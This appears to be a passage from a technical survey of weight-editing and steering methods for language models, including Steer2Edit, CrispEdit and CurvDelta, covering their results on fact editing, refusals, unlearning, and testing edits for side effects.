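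The scores also depend on how strictly we define success. CounterFact's original criterion only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, so an edit passes even if the new answer has a probability of 2 percent and the old one 1 percent. Liu and colleagues instead require the model to produce the new answer. By that standard, the recursive version of MEMIT generalised to only 54.4 percent of reworded prompts on Qwen3-8B after 1,000 CounterFact edits, although the different model may explain part of the gap from MEMIT's 88.6 percent on GPT-J. Both criteria test short answers to prompts about the edited fact. They don't measure whether the model draws the right conclusions from the new fact, which users need in longer conversations.

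### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

A fact has an obvious key, the name of its subject, but a tendency such as refusing harmful requests doesn't. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, a method from February 2026, use a steering vector to decide which weights to change. They compute a difference-of-means vector v for the attention output and the MLP output at each layer. They then consider the matrices that write to these outputs, one for each attention head and one column for each MLP neuron. Each such component W receives the edit

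ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. This choice of k̂ makes the edit easy to interpret. For any input, it multiplies the component's output along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. A positive λ therefore amplifies what the component already contributes to the behaviour, and a small negative λ weakens it.

The size of λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input:

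λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

The threshold t determines which components stay unchanged, and c sets the strength of the edits to the rest. With t = 0.16 and c = 0.04, a component with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.18 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

Steer2Edit limits side effects by editing few components. It has no counterpart to ROME's C⁻¹ for protecting particular inputs, and its formula doesn't predict how edits in different layers will combine. Sun and colleagues therefore find t and c by trial and error. They discard settings that produce repetitive or nonsensical text on 20 simple prompts, then choose the remaining setting with the strongest target behaviour on a validation set.

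In the table, safety is the percentage of the time a model refused harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks. General performance is its average accuracy, also as a percentage, on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Method | Refusals of harmful requests | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Unedited | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, moderate | 78.9 | 48.1 |
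| Llama 2 70B | Steering, strong | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unedited | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steering, best setting | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

The result on Qwen is a clear improvement, with 13 points more refusals at the same general accuracy. On Llama, Steer2Edit reached a level of safety that steering couldn't, but lost 16 points of accuracy. Someone who could accept 79 percent refusals would do better with moderate steering. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Steer2Edit raised refusals of harmful requests from 49.9 to 88.2 percent and lowered accuracy from 35.5 to 28.0. It also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 60.1 to 66.4 percent. When steering caused about as many of these mistaken refusals, the model refused only 60.5 percent of harmful requests.

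Steer2Edit also made Llama 3 8B prefer truthful answers more often, 53.1 percent of the time instead of 40.3, but general accuracy fell from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads, while those for shortening reasoning were mainly to MLP neurons across many layers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning fell from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Sun and colleagues also tried the KL-budgeted steering of Azizi and colleagues on this task, with the same budget of 0.001, but it did not shorten the reasoning (6,715 tokens). This fits the earlier finding that the bound behind that budget is very cautious, but Sun and colleagues also built the steering vector from their own examples, which may have been less effective.

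It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from editing weights. AUSteer, which changes activations but also selects individual units, reached 77.2 percent refusals at 30.2 percent accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter Llama. That is much closer to Steer2Edit's result than the unedited model's was. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods choose different components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the edit. Steer2Edit also has three settings to tune, while the simpler steering methods mostly vary only their strength.

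Editing only a few components matters more on some models than others. Removing the threshold, so that nearly every component changed, reduced Llama 3 8B's general accuracy to zero in the truthfulness test. On Gemma 2 2B, the same change slightly improved both truthfulness and accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to safety, using harmful prompts as the keys to edit and harmless ones as the keys to protect. Refusals on the 7-billion-parameter Llama rose only from 49.9 to 50.3 percent. They conclude that the projection is too restrictive for controlling behaviour. However, they applied AlphaEdit to a single MLP layer and Steer2Edit to the whole network, so the number of edited layers could explain the difference just as well.

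## Limiting weight edits with the curvature of the loss

ROME and its successors protect one layer's outputs rather than the model's predictions. To limit the damage to predictions more directly, we can choose text that represents the abilities we want to keep and measure the model's loss on it, which we call the capability loss. We then lower an edit loss, such as the negative log-probability of the new answers, while letting the capability loss rise by at most ε.

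### A quadratic budget

Let w be the list of weights we may edit and δ the change we make to them. To second order, the capability loss changes by

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀKδ

where g is its gradient and K its Hessian at the original weights. If training has brought the capability loss to a minimum, g is zero and the constraint becomes ½ δᵀKδ ≤ ε. If q is the gradient of the edit loss, the best small step points along −K⁻¹q, for the same reason that the best activation edit under a KL budget points along G⁻¹q.

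Suppose there are two weights, with K = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and ε = 0.02.

| Step | Change in the weights | Predicted rise in capability loss | Predicted fall in edit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, along −q | (−0.020, −0.020) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Scaled by inverse curvature | (−0.002, −0.199) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Second weight only | (0, −0.200) | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In the plain step, the change to the first weight accounts for 99 percent of the predicted increase in the original loss. Scaling the step by inverse curvature lowers the edit loss five times as much for the same predicted increase. Keeping the first weight fixed works almost as well, and recent methods for large models use this simpler rule. The rule fails if the edit depends on the fixed weight. With q = (1, 0), it can't lower the edit loss at all, while the step scaled by inverse curvature still lowers it by 0.02.

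An early example is Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 pruning method that used the inverse Hessian to remove weights from a network and adjust the others with the least increase in loss. During training, elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, penalizes changes to weights that have high Fisher curvature on earlier tasks.

### When the gradient isn't zero

Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss reaches a minimum, and the capability data is only a stand-in for the training data, so the gradient g of the capability loss may not be zero. Even a small gradient can matter. In the example, if g is (0, −0.1), the first-order term adds another 0.02 to the increase in capability loss from the last step, which doubles it.

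Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, remove the first-order term by constraining a different quantity, the Bregman divergence. For a loss ℓ and logits z before and z′ after the edit, it is

D = ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ(z′ − z)

Subtracting the linear part gives D a gradient of zero at the original weights, whether or not training has converged. Its Hessian there is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G for the weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, D does not depend on the correct token and equals the KL divergence from the original predictions to the edited ones.

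However, the capability loss can rise by much more than the limit on D. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and an edit lowers the first one's probability from 0.60 to 0.59. The KL divergence is 0.0002. If the first token is correct in 60 percent of such cases, the average loss also rises by 0.0002, because the increases when the first token is correct nearly cancel the decreases when the second is correct. If the first token is correct every time, the loss rises by 0.017. The constraint keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, but does little to limit the increase in loss where those predictions were miscalibrated.

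### Kronecker-factored curvature

The second MLP matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B has about 59 million weights, so its block of G would have over 3 quadrillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces this block with two much smaller matrices.

Let k be the input to a weight matrix W, and g the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the output Wk. The gradient with respect to W is then gkᵀ. K-FAC computes

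C = average of kkᵀ, and S = average of ggᵀ

and approximates the cost of an edit Δ as ½ trace(SΔCΔᵀ). Together the two matrices have about 222 million entries. If u is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ, the edit uvᵀ has curvature λμ.

The exact block averages the products of kkᵀ and ggᵀ over texts, whereas K-FAC multiplies their averages. Suppose k and g are single numbers, with k² = 1 and g² = 9 in one text and k² = 9 and g² = 1 in another. The true average product is 9, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. If k² and g² are both 1 in one text and both 9 in the other, the true average is 41, and K-FAC still gives 25. The usual version of K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers.

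C is the matrix ROME uses to protect stored keys. S measures how sensitive the rest of the network is to each direction of the layer's output, which ROME doesn't take into account. But S makes no difference if we fix the whole new output for a key, because minimising the K-FAC penalty subject to Δk = r gives ROME's formula whatever S is. S helps only if several outputs would produce the right answer and the optimisation isn't restricted to one of them, as when we train on the edit loss directly.

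### CrispEdit

CrispEdit fine-tunes a few MLP matrices on the new facts but removes the high-curvature part of each gradient. It first ranks all the directions uvᵀ by their curvature λμ and blocks the highest until they account for a fraction γ of the total curvature. In the two-weight example, γ = 0.9 blocks the first weight, which has 99 percent of the curvature. At each training step, the method rewrites the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of S and C, sets the blocked entries to zero, and converts the result back, which avoids building the full projection matrix.

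For edits that arrive over time, a sequential version computes C and S for each new batch and averages them into the stored ones, so later edits also avoid directions that matter to earlier edits. It doesn't need to keep the old examples. When Ikram and colleagues computed the factors from the answer tokens alone, 12 percent of edits worked, compared with 71 percent when they included the question. The two runs also used different batch sizes, and they aren't sure what caused the gap.

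They also prove that AlphaEdit's projection is a stricter special case. An edit that leaves a layer's output unchanged for every capability input also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction. The converse doesn't hold, because later layers may not pass on some changes in the output. The proof covers only directions with exactly zero curvature. In practice both methods use a cut-off, and AlphaEdit may then allow directions that the other method doesn't.

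A small network gives a cleaner test of the approximations. LeNet-5, an early image classifier, was trained to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned on pictures of clothing with projected gradients. Projections based on the Gauss-Newton matrix preserved digit recognition about as well as those based on the exact Hessian, and K-FAC came reasonably close. Projections based only on input activations did worse.

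### CrispEdit on language models

In the main experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct received 3,000 edits from each of three datasets: ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, which contains real changes to Wikidata. The edited model wrote out its answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they were correct. The table shows the results for ZsRE. "With template" means that the prompt included an instruction to answer the question. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. All columns but the last are percentages.

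| Method | Edits correct, with template | Edits correct, question alone | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning, same layers | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| LocBF-FT (one tuned layer) | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 22 min |
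| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 44 min |

CrispEdit inserted the most facts when the prompt used the template, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, the model edited with CrispEdit still answered 77.4 percent correctly with the template, while accuracy with AlphaEdit had fallen to 0.3 percent. Ikram and colleagues report that 3,000 edits take six minutes on one graphics card once the curvature is cached, so their run times don't seem to include estimating the curvature.

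Without the template, the ranking depends on the dataset. AlphaEdit recalled 50.5 percent of CounterFact edits and CrispEdit 38.4 percent. On WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit recalled 73.9 percent and CrispEdit 28.4 percent, but AlphaEdit did much more damage to other abilities. Some of CrispEdit's lead may also come from tuning. Its γ was 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact, the best values in a sweep that appears to use the same edits. With the template and γ = 0.9, it scored 71.2 percent on ZsRE, almost the same as AlphaEdit.

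Much of what the projection preserves seems to be the model's ability to write normally. Plain fine-tuning barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but damaged performance on the two tests that require longer answers. In the published examples, the fine-tuned model gives the right answer and then repeats it over and over. This repetition explains why the model scored 99.1 percent on an older test that supplies the correct preceding tokens, but 46.8 percent when it had to write by itself.

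CrispEdit was less successful at protecting related facts. On CounterFact, the score for facts that should not have changed fell from 89.4 to 55.2 percent, compared with 69.1 percent after AlphaEdit. The claim that CrispEdit reduces capabilities by less than 1 percent on average covers only the five general benchmarks. Results were also weaker on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. After the ZsRE edits, its IFEval score dropped from 48.3 to 32.8 percent and its MMLU score from 61.9 to 57.8 percent.

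### CurvDelta

Projecting each gradient keeps the total change inside the low-curvature subspace only if the optimiser follows the projected gradients exactly. CrispEdit uses Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose the allowed direction is (1, 3) and the projected gradient is (0.1, 0.3). Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it moves roughly along (1, 1), which is outside the allowed subspace.

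Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, build the projection into the edit itself. They train a matrix δ without restrictions, but the change they add to the weights is

ΔW = P_out δ P_in

where P_out removes the leading eigenvectors of S and P_in removes those of C. Whatever the optimiser does to δ, ΔW stays inside the subspace. The loss to preserve is the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over a preservation set. A variant, CurvLoRA, makes δ a product of two thin matrices, which takes less memory.

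This projection is stricter than CrispEdit's because it removes every direction that involves a leading eigenvector of either factor. Suppose C has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and S has 10 and 0.1. Pairing their eigenvectors gives four directions, with curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. With γ = 0.8, CrispEdit blocks only the direction with curvature 100, while CurvDelta blocks all but the one with curvature 0.1, so values of γ are not comparable between the two methods.

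Xiao and colleagues also derive a bound on the predicted preservation loss:

½ Σ κ_l ‖ΔW_l‖²

The sum runs over the edited matrices, the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and κ_l is the largest curvature left in the subspace for matrix l. Both the curvature and the edit must be small to stay within a budget ε.

### Learning new skills

The method also applies to skills. Xiao and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B and Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 examples of mathematics or programming, using 256 web texts as the preservation set. Each cell in the table gives the average score on the new skill, followed by the average on three tests of general knowledge. Replay means mixing examples from the preservation set into the training data.

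| Method | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, programming | Llama, mathematics | Llama, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 / 24.2 | 7.1 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 45.6 | 15.9 / 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.3 / 18.1 | 20.0 / 21.6 | 36.0 / 31.7 | 38.5 / 40.4 |
| Replay | 21.6 / 14.4 | 19.1 / 23.1 | 36.6 / 42.5 | 40.3 / 40.8 |
| LoRA | 20.4 / 15.6 | 17.3 / 23.1 | 34.2 / 32.3 | 38.2 / 44.0 |
| CrispEdit | 19.0 / 23.4 | 19.2 / 23.6 | 36.0 / 36.9 | 39.3 / 40.3 |
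| CurvLoRA | 19.2 / 21.3 | 18.6 / 23.1 | 33.3 / 44.7 | 38.9 / 43.5 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 / 22.9 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 34.7 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 44.4 |

CurvDelta learned nearly as much as fine-tuning, or more, and always forgot less. Its advantage over simpler methods is less consistent. When Llama was trained on mathematics, Replay learned more and forgot less than CurvDelta, and it needs no curvature estimate. When Llama was trained on programming, ordinary LoRA retained almost as much of the model's knowledge as CurvDelta but learned slightly less. Neither Replay nor LoRA is reliably better than CurvDelta, though, because both retained less general knowledge than fine-tuning when Gemma was trained on mathematics.

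### Removing knowledge

The main unlearning test was TOFU, in which a model must forget some of a set of fictional authors and remember the rest. Ideally, the model then behaves like one retrained without the forgotten authors. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B after forgetting 10 percent of the authors with the SimNPO unlearning loss. The first column is the base-10 logarithm of a p-value that compares each model with the retrained one, so values near zero are better.

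| Method | Similarity to retrained model | Probability of forgotten answers (%) | General usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | – | 10.6 | 64.6 |
| Before unlearning | −26.8 | 99.2 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning | −1.4 | 14.4 | 38.9 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| LoRA | −13.5 | 18.2 | 64.6 |
| CurvLoRA | −3.7 | 3.4 | 62.5 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 | 6.5 | 63.2 |

CurvDelta was the only method here that made models forget convincingly and left them as useful as before. A further experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama suggests that curvature is responsible for at least part of this. Xiao and colleagues replaced the low-curvature subspace with random or high-curvature subspaces of the same dimension. At the highest learning rate, models edited in either of these subspaces became less useful and still forgot less than the model edited in the low-curvature subspace.

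Keeping the change inside the subspace mattered less. Projecting gradients before Adam instead, with the same projection matrices, lowered usefulness by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, although the model also resembled the retrained one less closely. That drop is too small to explain the gap between CrispEdit and CurvDelta, which probably comes mostly from the choice of subspace or from tuning.

The projection can't make up for a poor unlearning loss. With a cruder loss that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, CurvDelta kept the 8B model useful, but the similarity score was −228.7. On MUSE, a test based on real books, CurvDelta with SimNPO reduced the score for retained knowledge from 69.1 to 55.8. VILA, a LoRA-based unlearning method, scored 59.0 on retained knowledge, although it removed much less of the memorised text.

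### Comparing the budget with the measured divergence

A projection restricts the direction of an edit but not its size. In the two-weight example, a step of (0, −2) stays in the low-curvature direction, but the predicted increase in loss is 2, a hundred times the budget. CrispEdit's algorithm never uses the budget ε. It trains for up to 25 steps and stops early once the edit loss is low. CurvDelta's bound depends on the size of the edit, but nothing in its training limits that size, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

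After training, Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence on data that the 3B Llama was supposed to retain. These are four of their nine settings for CurvLoRA.

| Learning rate | γ | Measured KL | K-FAC prediction | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.0000000058 | 0.0000017 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.0000000005 | 0.000000012 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.000000091 | 0.000030 |
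| 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00000012 |

The measured divergence is about 2,400 to 1 million times the supposed upper bound and 800,000 to 25 million times the K-FAC prediction. Xiao and colleagues say that the local model works on a smaller numerical scale and stress that all three quantities rise and fall together. The ranking is useful for choosing γ, but someone who set ε = 0.001 and trusted the bound would have accepted all of these edits, even though the smallest measured divergence is 13 times ε.

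A mistake in scaling the K-FAC factors could make every prediction too small by the same ratio, but the ratio of measured to predicted divergence varies about thirtyfold. The predicted divergence also grows too quickly with the learning rate. With γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the predicted divergence 16-fold but the measured divergence only 1.9-fold. We might expect this if the edits are too large for the quadratic formula to describe, but errors in K-FAC could also contribute.

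The comparison with other methods on this task is also mixed. The times include estimating the curvature.

| Method | Measured KL on retained data | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.624 | 537 | 27.5 |
| CrispEdit | 0.752 | 2,482 | 40.8 |
| CurvDelta | 0.149 | 1,004 | 38.4 |
| LoRA | 0.043 | 674 | 17.9 |
| CurvLoRA | 0.013 | 866 | 24.4 |

CrispEdit changed the model's predictions on retained data more than unprotected fine-tuning did. This may not be its best performance, because the developers of a competing method ran these tests, and Ikram and colleagues designed CrispEdit for factual edits. Still, a low-curvature projection alone doesn't guarantee a small change. LoRA had a lower divergence than CurvDelta without using curvature, but it also removed much less of what it was supposed to remove.

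A practical remedy is to measure the divergence on held-out text and, if it exceeds the limit, multiply the finished ΔW by a number between 0 and 1, much as backtracking shrinks activation edits. This keeps ΔW in the same subspace, but we would then have to check that the smaller edit still works.

### Choosing the text that represents capability

Curvature is averaged over a particular dataset, so it can only protect abilities that the dataset exercises. CrispEdit uses Wikipedia, and a small sample is enough. With γ = 0.9, GSM8K accuracy after the ZsRE edits was 50.0 percent without projection, 57.5 percent with curvature from 10 samples, 74.0 percent with 50, and 72.0 percent with 100,000. The edits may have mainly damaged fluent writing, which almost any text exercises. That would help explain how 50 encyclopedia samples could protect mathematical reasoning.

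Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the amount of preservation data made little difference to unlearning when they varied it from a quarter to four times the amount of data to be forgotten. On TOFU, however, they took this data from the authors the model should remember, so it closely matched what they wanted to protect. Both papers varied the amount of text, but neither compared different kinds of text on the same edit, which would show how much a poor match weakens preservation.

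Average curvature can also understate how much a direction matters on rare texts. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 along one weight on one text in 10,000, and zero on the others. The average is 0.1, so that weight looks safer to edit than one with a curvature of 1 on every text. Memorised facts may behave like this. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated K-FAC factors for OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from about 20 million tokens. At one MLP layer, inputs from memorised passages activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorised passages did.

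When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of the weights, the model recited much less memorised text and still did well at logical reasoning, but it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Directions with low average curvature can therefore still be in use. This could help explain why CrispEdit preserved general benchmarks but damaged related facts on CounterFact. The evidence is indirect, because removing part of a weight matrix differs from adding a fact to it. CrispEdit's GSM8K scores also show no matching loss in arithmetic.

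If we know which behaviour we need to preserve, we can estimate curvature from examples of it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, and measures curvature on harmful prompts paired with refusals. General text would contain few refusals. The paper uses the empirical Fisher matrix, so the earlier warning about that approximation applies.

### Curvature along a long edit

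Even a well-estimated K describes the curvature only at the starting weights. In the two-weight example, suppose that changing the second weight by b actually increases the loss by ½b² + 50b⁴. The curvature at b = 0 is still 1, so the method allows b = −0.2. But the curvature there is 25, and the loss increases by 0.10, five times the limit.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe another way that fine-tuning can damage safety after a safe start. Even if the first gradient of a fine-tuning task has no component in the directions to which safety is sensitive, the curvature of the task's own loss can turn later gradients towards them. If the weights accelerate in a sensitive direction at a constant rate a, they move ½at² after time t. If the safety loss has curvature λ in that direction, the damage is ½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴/8, so doubling the training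 time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage that grows at this rate early in training, under assumptions that include a sufficiently strong coupling between the two losses.

They conclude that projections which protect only the initially sensitive directions give false reassurance, but their scaling law describes ordinary gradient descent, which can turn toward those directions during training. CurvDelta projects the total weight change, so it can't move the weights in the directions it blocked at the start. CrispEdit also mostly avoids those directions, though Adam lets some movement through. With either method, other directions can still become sensitive as the weights change.

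It is unclear how much this matters for language models. In the LeNet-5 experiment, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25 percent. For language models, CrispEdit estimates the capability curvature once, from the original weights, and its sequential version only adds curvature from new edits. CurvDelta also keeps its initial subspace throughout training, even over 100,000 examples. One could test this directly by recomputing C and S partway through and checking how much of the edit now lies in high-curvature directions, but neither paper reports such a measurement for a language model.

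## Testing an edit for side effects

We use the same local model to choose an edit and to predict its side effects, so an error in that model can make both wrong. Xiao and colleagues, for example, measured KL divergences thousands of times larger than the limit their formula predicted. We therefore need to run the edited model on prompts we didn't use to choose or tune the edit, and compare its output with the unedited model's.

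### Matching the effect and counting the failures

We first choose a measure of the intended behaviour and a few target levels, such as showing it in 30, 50 and 70 percent of responses. For each method, we search for the strength that reaches each level on one set of prompts, then measure side effects at that strength on another set. Wang and colleagues matched FishBack and its competitors in a similar way for verb endings.

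Some methods can't reach the target effect on certain prompts at any strength, and leaving those prompts out distorts the comparison. Suppose method A reaches the target on 90 of 100 prompts with an average off-target KL of 0.05, and method B reaches it on 30 with an average of 0.02. B seems to have smaller side effects, but if its 30 prompts are the easy ones, A's average on them might be 0.01. We should therefore report how often each method reached the target, compare side effects on the prompts where both did, and describe what happened on the rest.

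Failures tend to cluster by behaviour, so an average over behaviours can hide them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests how well a method reproduces the responses a model gives on the rare occasions when it shows a behaviour unprompted. Steering produced the behaviour often enough in every run on 12 of 21 tasks, and in no run on the other 9. In a larger set of 108 cases, steering never failed on em dashes or Chinese characters and always failed on contrastive phrasing.

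The kind of failure can also suggest its cause. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests of writing styles, Qwen's failures were more often incoherent text, and Llama's were more often coherent text without the style. Incoherent text suggests that the edit did damage before it had enough effect, while coherent text without the style suggests a poor direction or too little strength.

### What each test can detect

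| Test | Damage it detects | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Any sizeable shift in next-token probabilities, even if no benchmark scores it | Changes to very unlikely tokens, and changes on other kinds of prompt |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | A general loss of fluency or knowledge | Changes on a few important tokens, and loops in the model's own writing |
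| Task accuracy | Loss of a particular ability | Changes in tone, honesty or safety |
| Behaviours related to the target | Unwanted changes in character, such as more flattery | Behaviours missing from the list, and errors by the judge |
| Long generations | Repetition, drift and errors that build up | Rare failures, unless we generate a great many responses |

To measure the KL divergence, we give the original and edited models the same text, including some that the edited model wrote, and compare their predictions at every position. Reporting the largest values alongside the mean helps reveal a few badly affected tokens that the mean could hide.

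Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, usually measured on text that people wrote. It can stay the same when predictions change, because gains and losses cancel. For example, if an edit raises the log-probability of half the tokens by 0.1 and lowers that of the other half by 0.1, perplexity doesn't change. The test also supplies the correct preceding words for each prediction, so it can miss an edit that makes the model repeat itself when generating its own text.

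Multiple-choice tests share this weakness, as CrispEdit's experiments with plain fine-tuning showed. They are also sensitive to the order of the options. Kelkar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B had a 93 percent bias towards option A on their sycophancy questions, so they asked every question in both orders. Otherwise, an edit that only weakened the preference for A could have appeared to change the model's sycophancy.

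### Random directions as a control

We can test how much of an effect comes from the chosen direction by adding random vectors of the same length. Kelkar and colleagues compared random vectors with the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge). On Gemma, the random vectors changed the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by −0.15 on average, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that. On Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors had a much larger effect. The role vectors' effects there were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean, and CAA did no better.

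Random vectors of the same length as the edit can still be too weak a control for side effects, because they typically have very little of their length along the few directions to which the network is most sensitive. Suppose one of 4,096 directions has a Fisher eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest have 0.01. A steering vector with 1 percent of its squared length along the sensitive direction causes about 40 times the KL divergence of a typical random vector. A useful second control is a set of random vectors scaled to cause the same measured KL divergence as the edit. If these damage performance on a task as much as the edit does, the size of the change in the model's output explains the damage.

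Another control is a vector computed from shuffled labels. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, randomly divide the training examples into two groups and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. The resulting vector comes from real activations but has no systematic connection to the concept.

### Separating preference from utility

If an edited model stops producing flattering answers, it may have become less inclined to flatter, or it may have stopped producing sensible answers of any kind. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate these two effects and measure both for steering vectors and weight edits. They write all the edits in one form:

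h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b, a LoRA adapter changes only W, and fine-tuning a single layer can change both. A single multiplier m sets the strength of any of these edits, including weight edits, which people normally apply at full strength.

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues take one answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities the model gives to these answers. They assume that each probability is the product of two factors: the probability of giving a valid answer at all, which is the same for both, and the probability of preferring that side. This gives

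preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

| Edit | P₊ | P₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Moderate | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Strong | 0.018 | 0.001 | 2.9 | −3.9 |

In this made-up example, the strong edit produces the larger preference, but the table shows that the model has nearly stopped giving either answer. Edits chosen with a gradient often target log-odds, which don't measure this side effect because anything that makes both answers less likely by the same factor cancels in the ratio.

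The experiments used Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14, with questions about psychopathic tendencies, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark. Steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of one MLP matrix produced similar curves. Preference changed almost in proportion to m near zero, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the edit grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

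Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model's usual activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further they are from it. They describe the decline with a "validity" factor,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the multiplier at which the edited activation is closest to the surface, and L and p control how fast validity falls. Positive and negative multipliers have separate values of all three. The two curves are then

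preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + b₁

utility log-odds = cD(m) + b₂

The term αm is the direct push towards the target. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume the steering direction is nearly at right angles to whatever determines utility.

For example, with α = 1, L = 4, p = ½ and the remaining offsets at zero, preference is 0.49 and validity is 0.97 at m = 0.5. At m = 4, preference rises to 1.79 but validity falls to 0.45. Increasing m to 20 adds only 0.2 to preference and reduces validity to 0.10. Validity has a slope of zero at m = 0 in this example, so a first-order approximation there would predict no loss of utility at any strength.

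The curves fit the measurements closely, with R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) between 0.83 and 0.99 for preference and at least 0.96 for utility. These fits are weaker evidence for the explanation than the R² values suggest, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and many other smooth curves that rise and flatten would also fit the preference data well. Xu and colleagues don't measure how far the edited activations are from the usual ones, so the fits can't distinguish their explanation from other nonlinear responses in later layers.

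In a more demanding transfer test, they fitted the curves on training examples and used them, unchanged, to predict results on test examples. For steering vectors, average R² was 0.53 to 0.88 for preference and 0.78 to 0.99 for utility. For weight edits it was often negative, meaning a constant would have predicted better, and the worst value was −12.03. The curves describe one set of measurements well, but we can't rely on them to choose a strength for new prompts.

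The utility score also measures less than its name implies, because it covers only two reference answers to each prompt. A model that gives a different but equally good answer scores lower, and the score doesn't detect damage to unrelated tasks.

The analysis led to a training method, SPLIT, which keeps both answers likely while pushing their log-odds apart by a set margin. On the AxBench concepts, SPLIT's steering vector for Gemma scored 1.65 out of 2 on a scale that combines concept presence, relevance and fluency. A difference-of-means vector scored 1.06, and RePS, an earlier training method, scored 1.56. RePS scored slightly higher than SPLIT for both kinds of weight edit on Gemma. The test used only eight examples for each of the ten concepts, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

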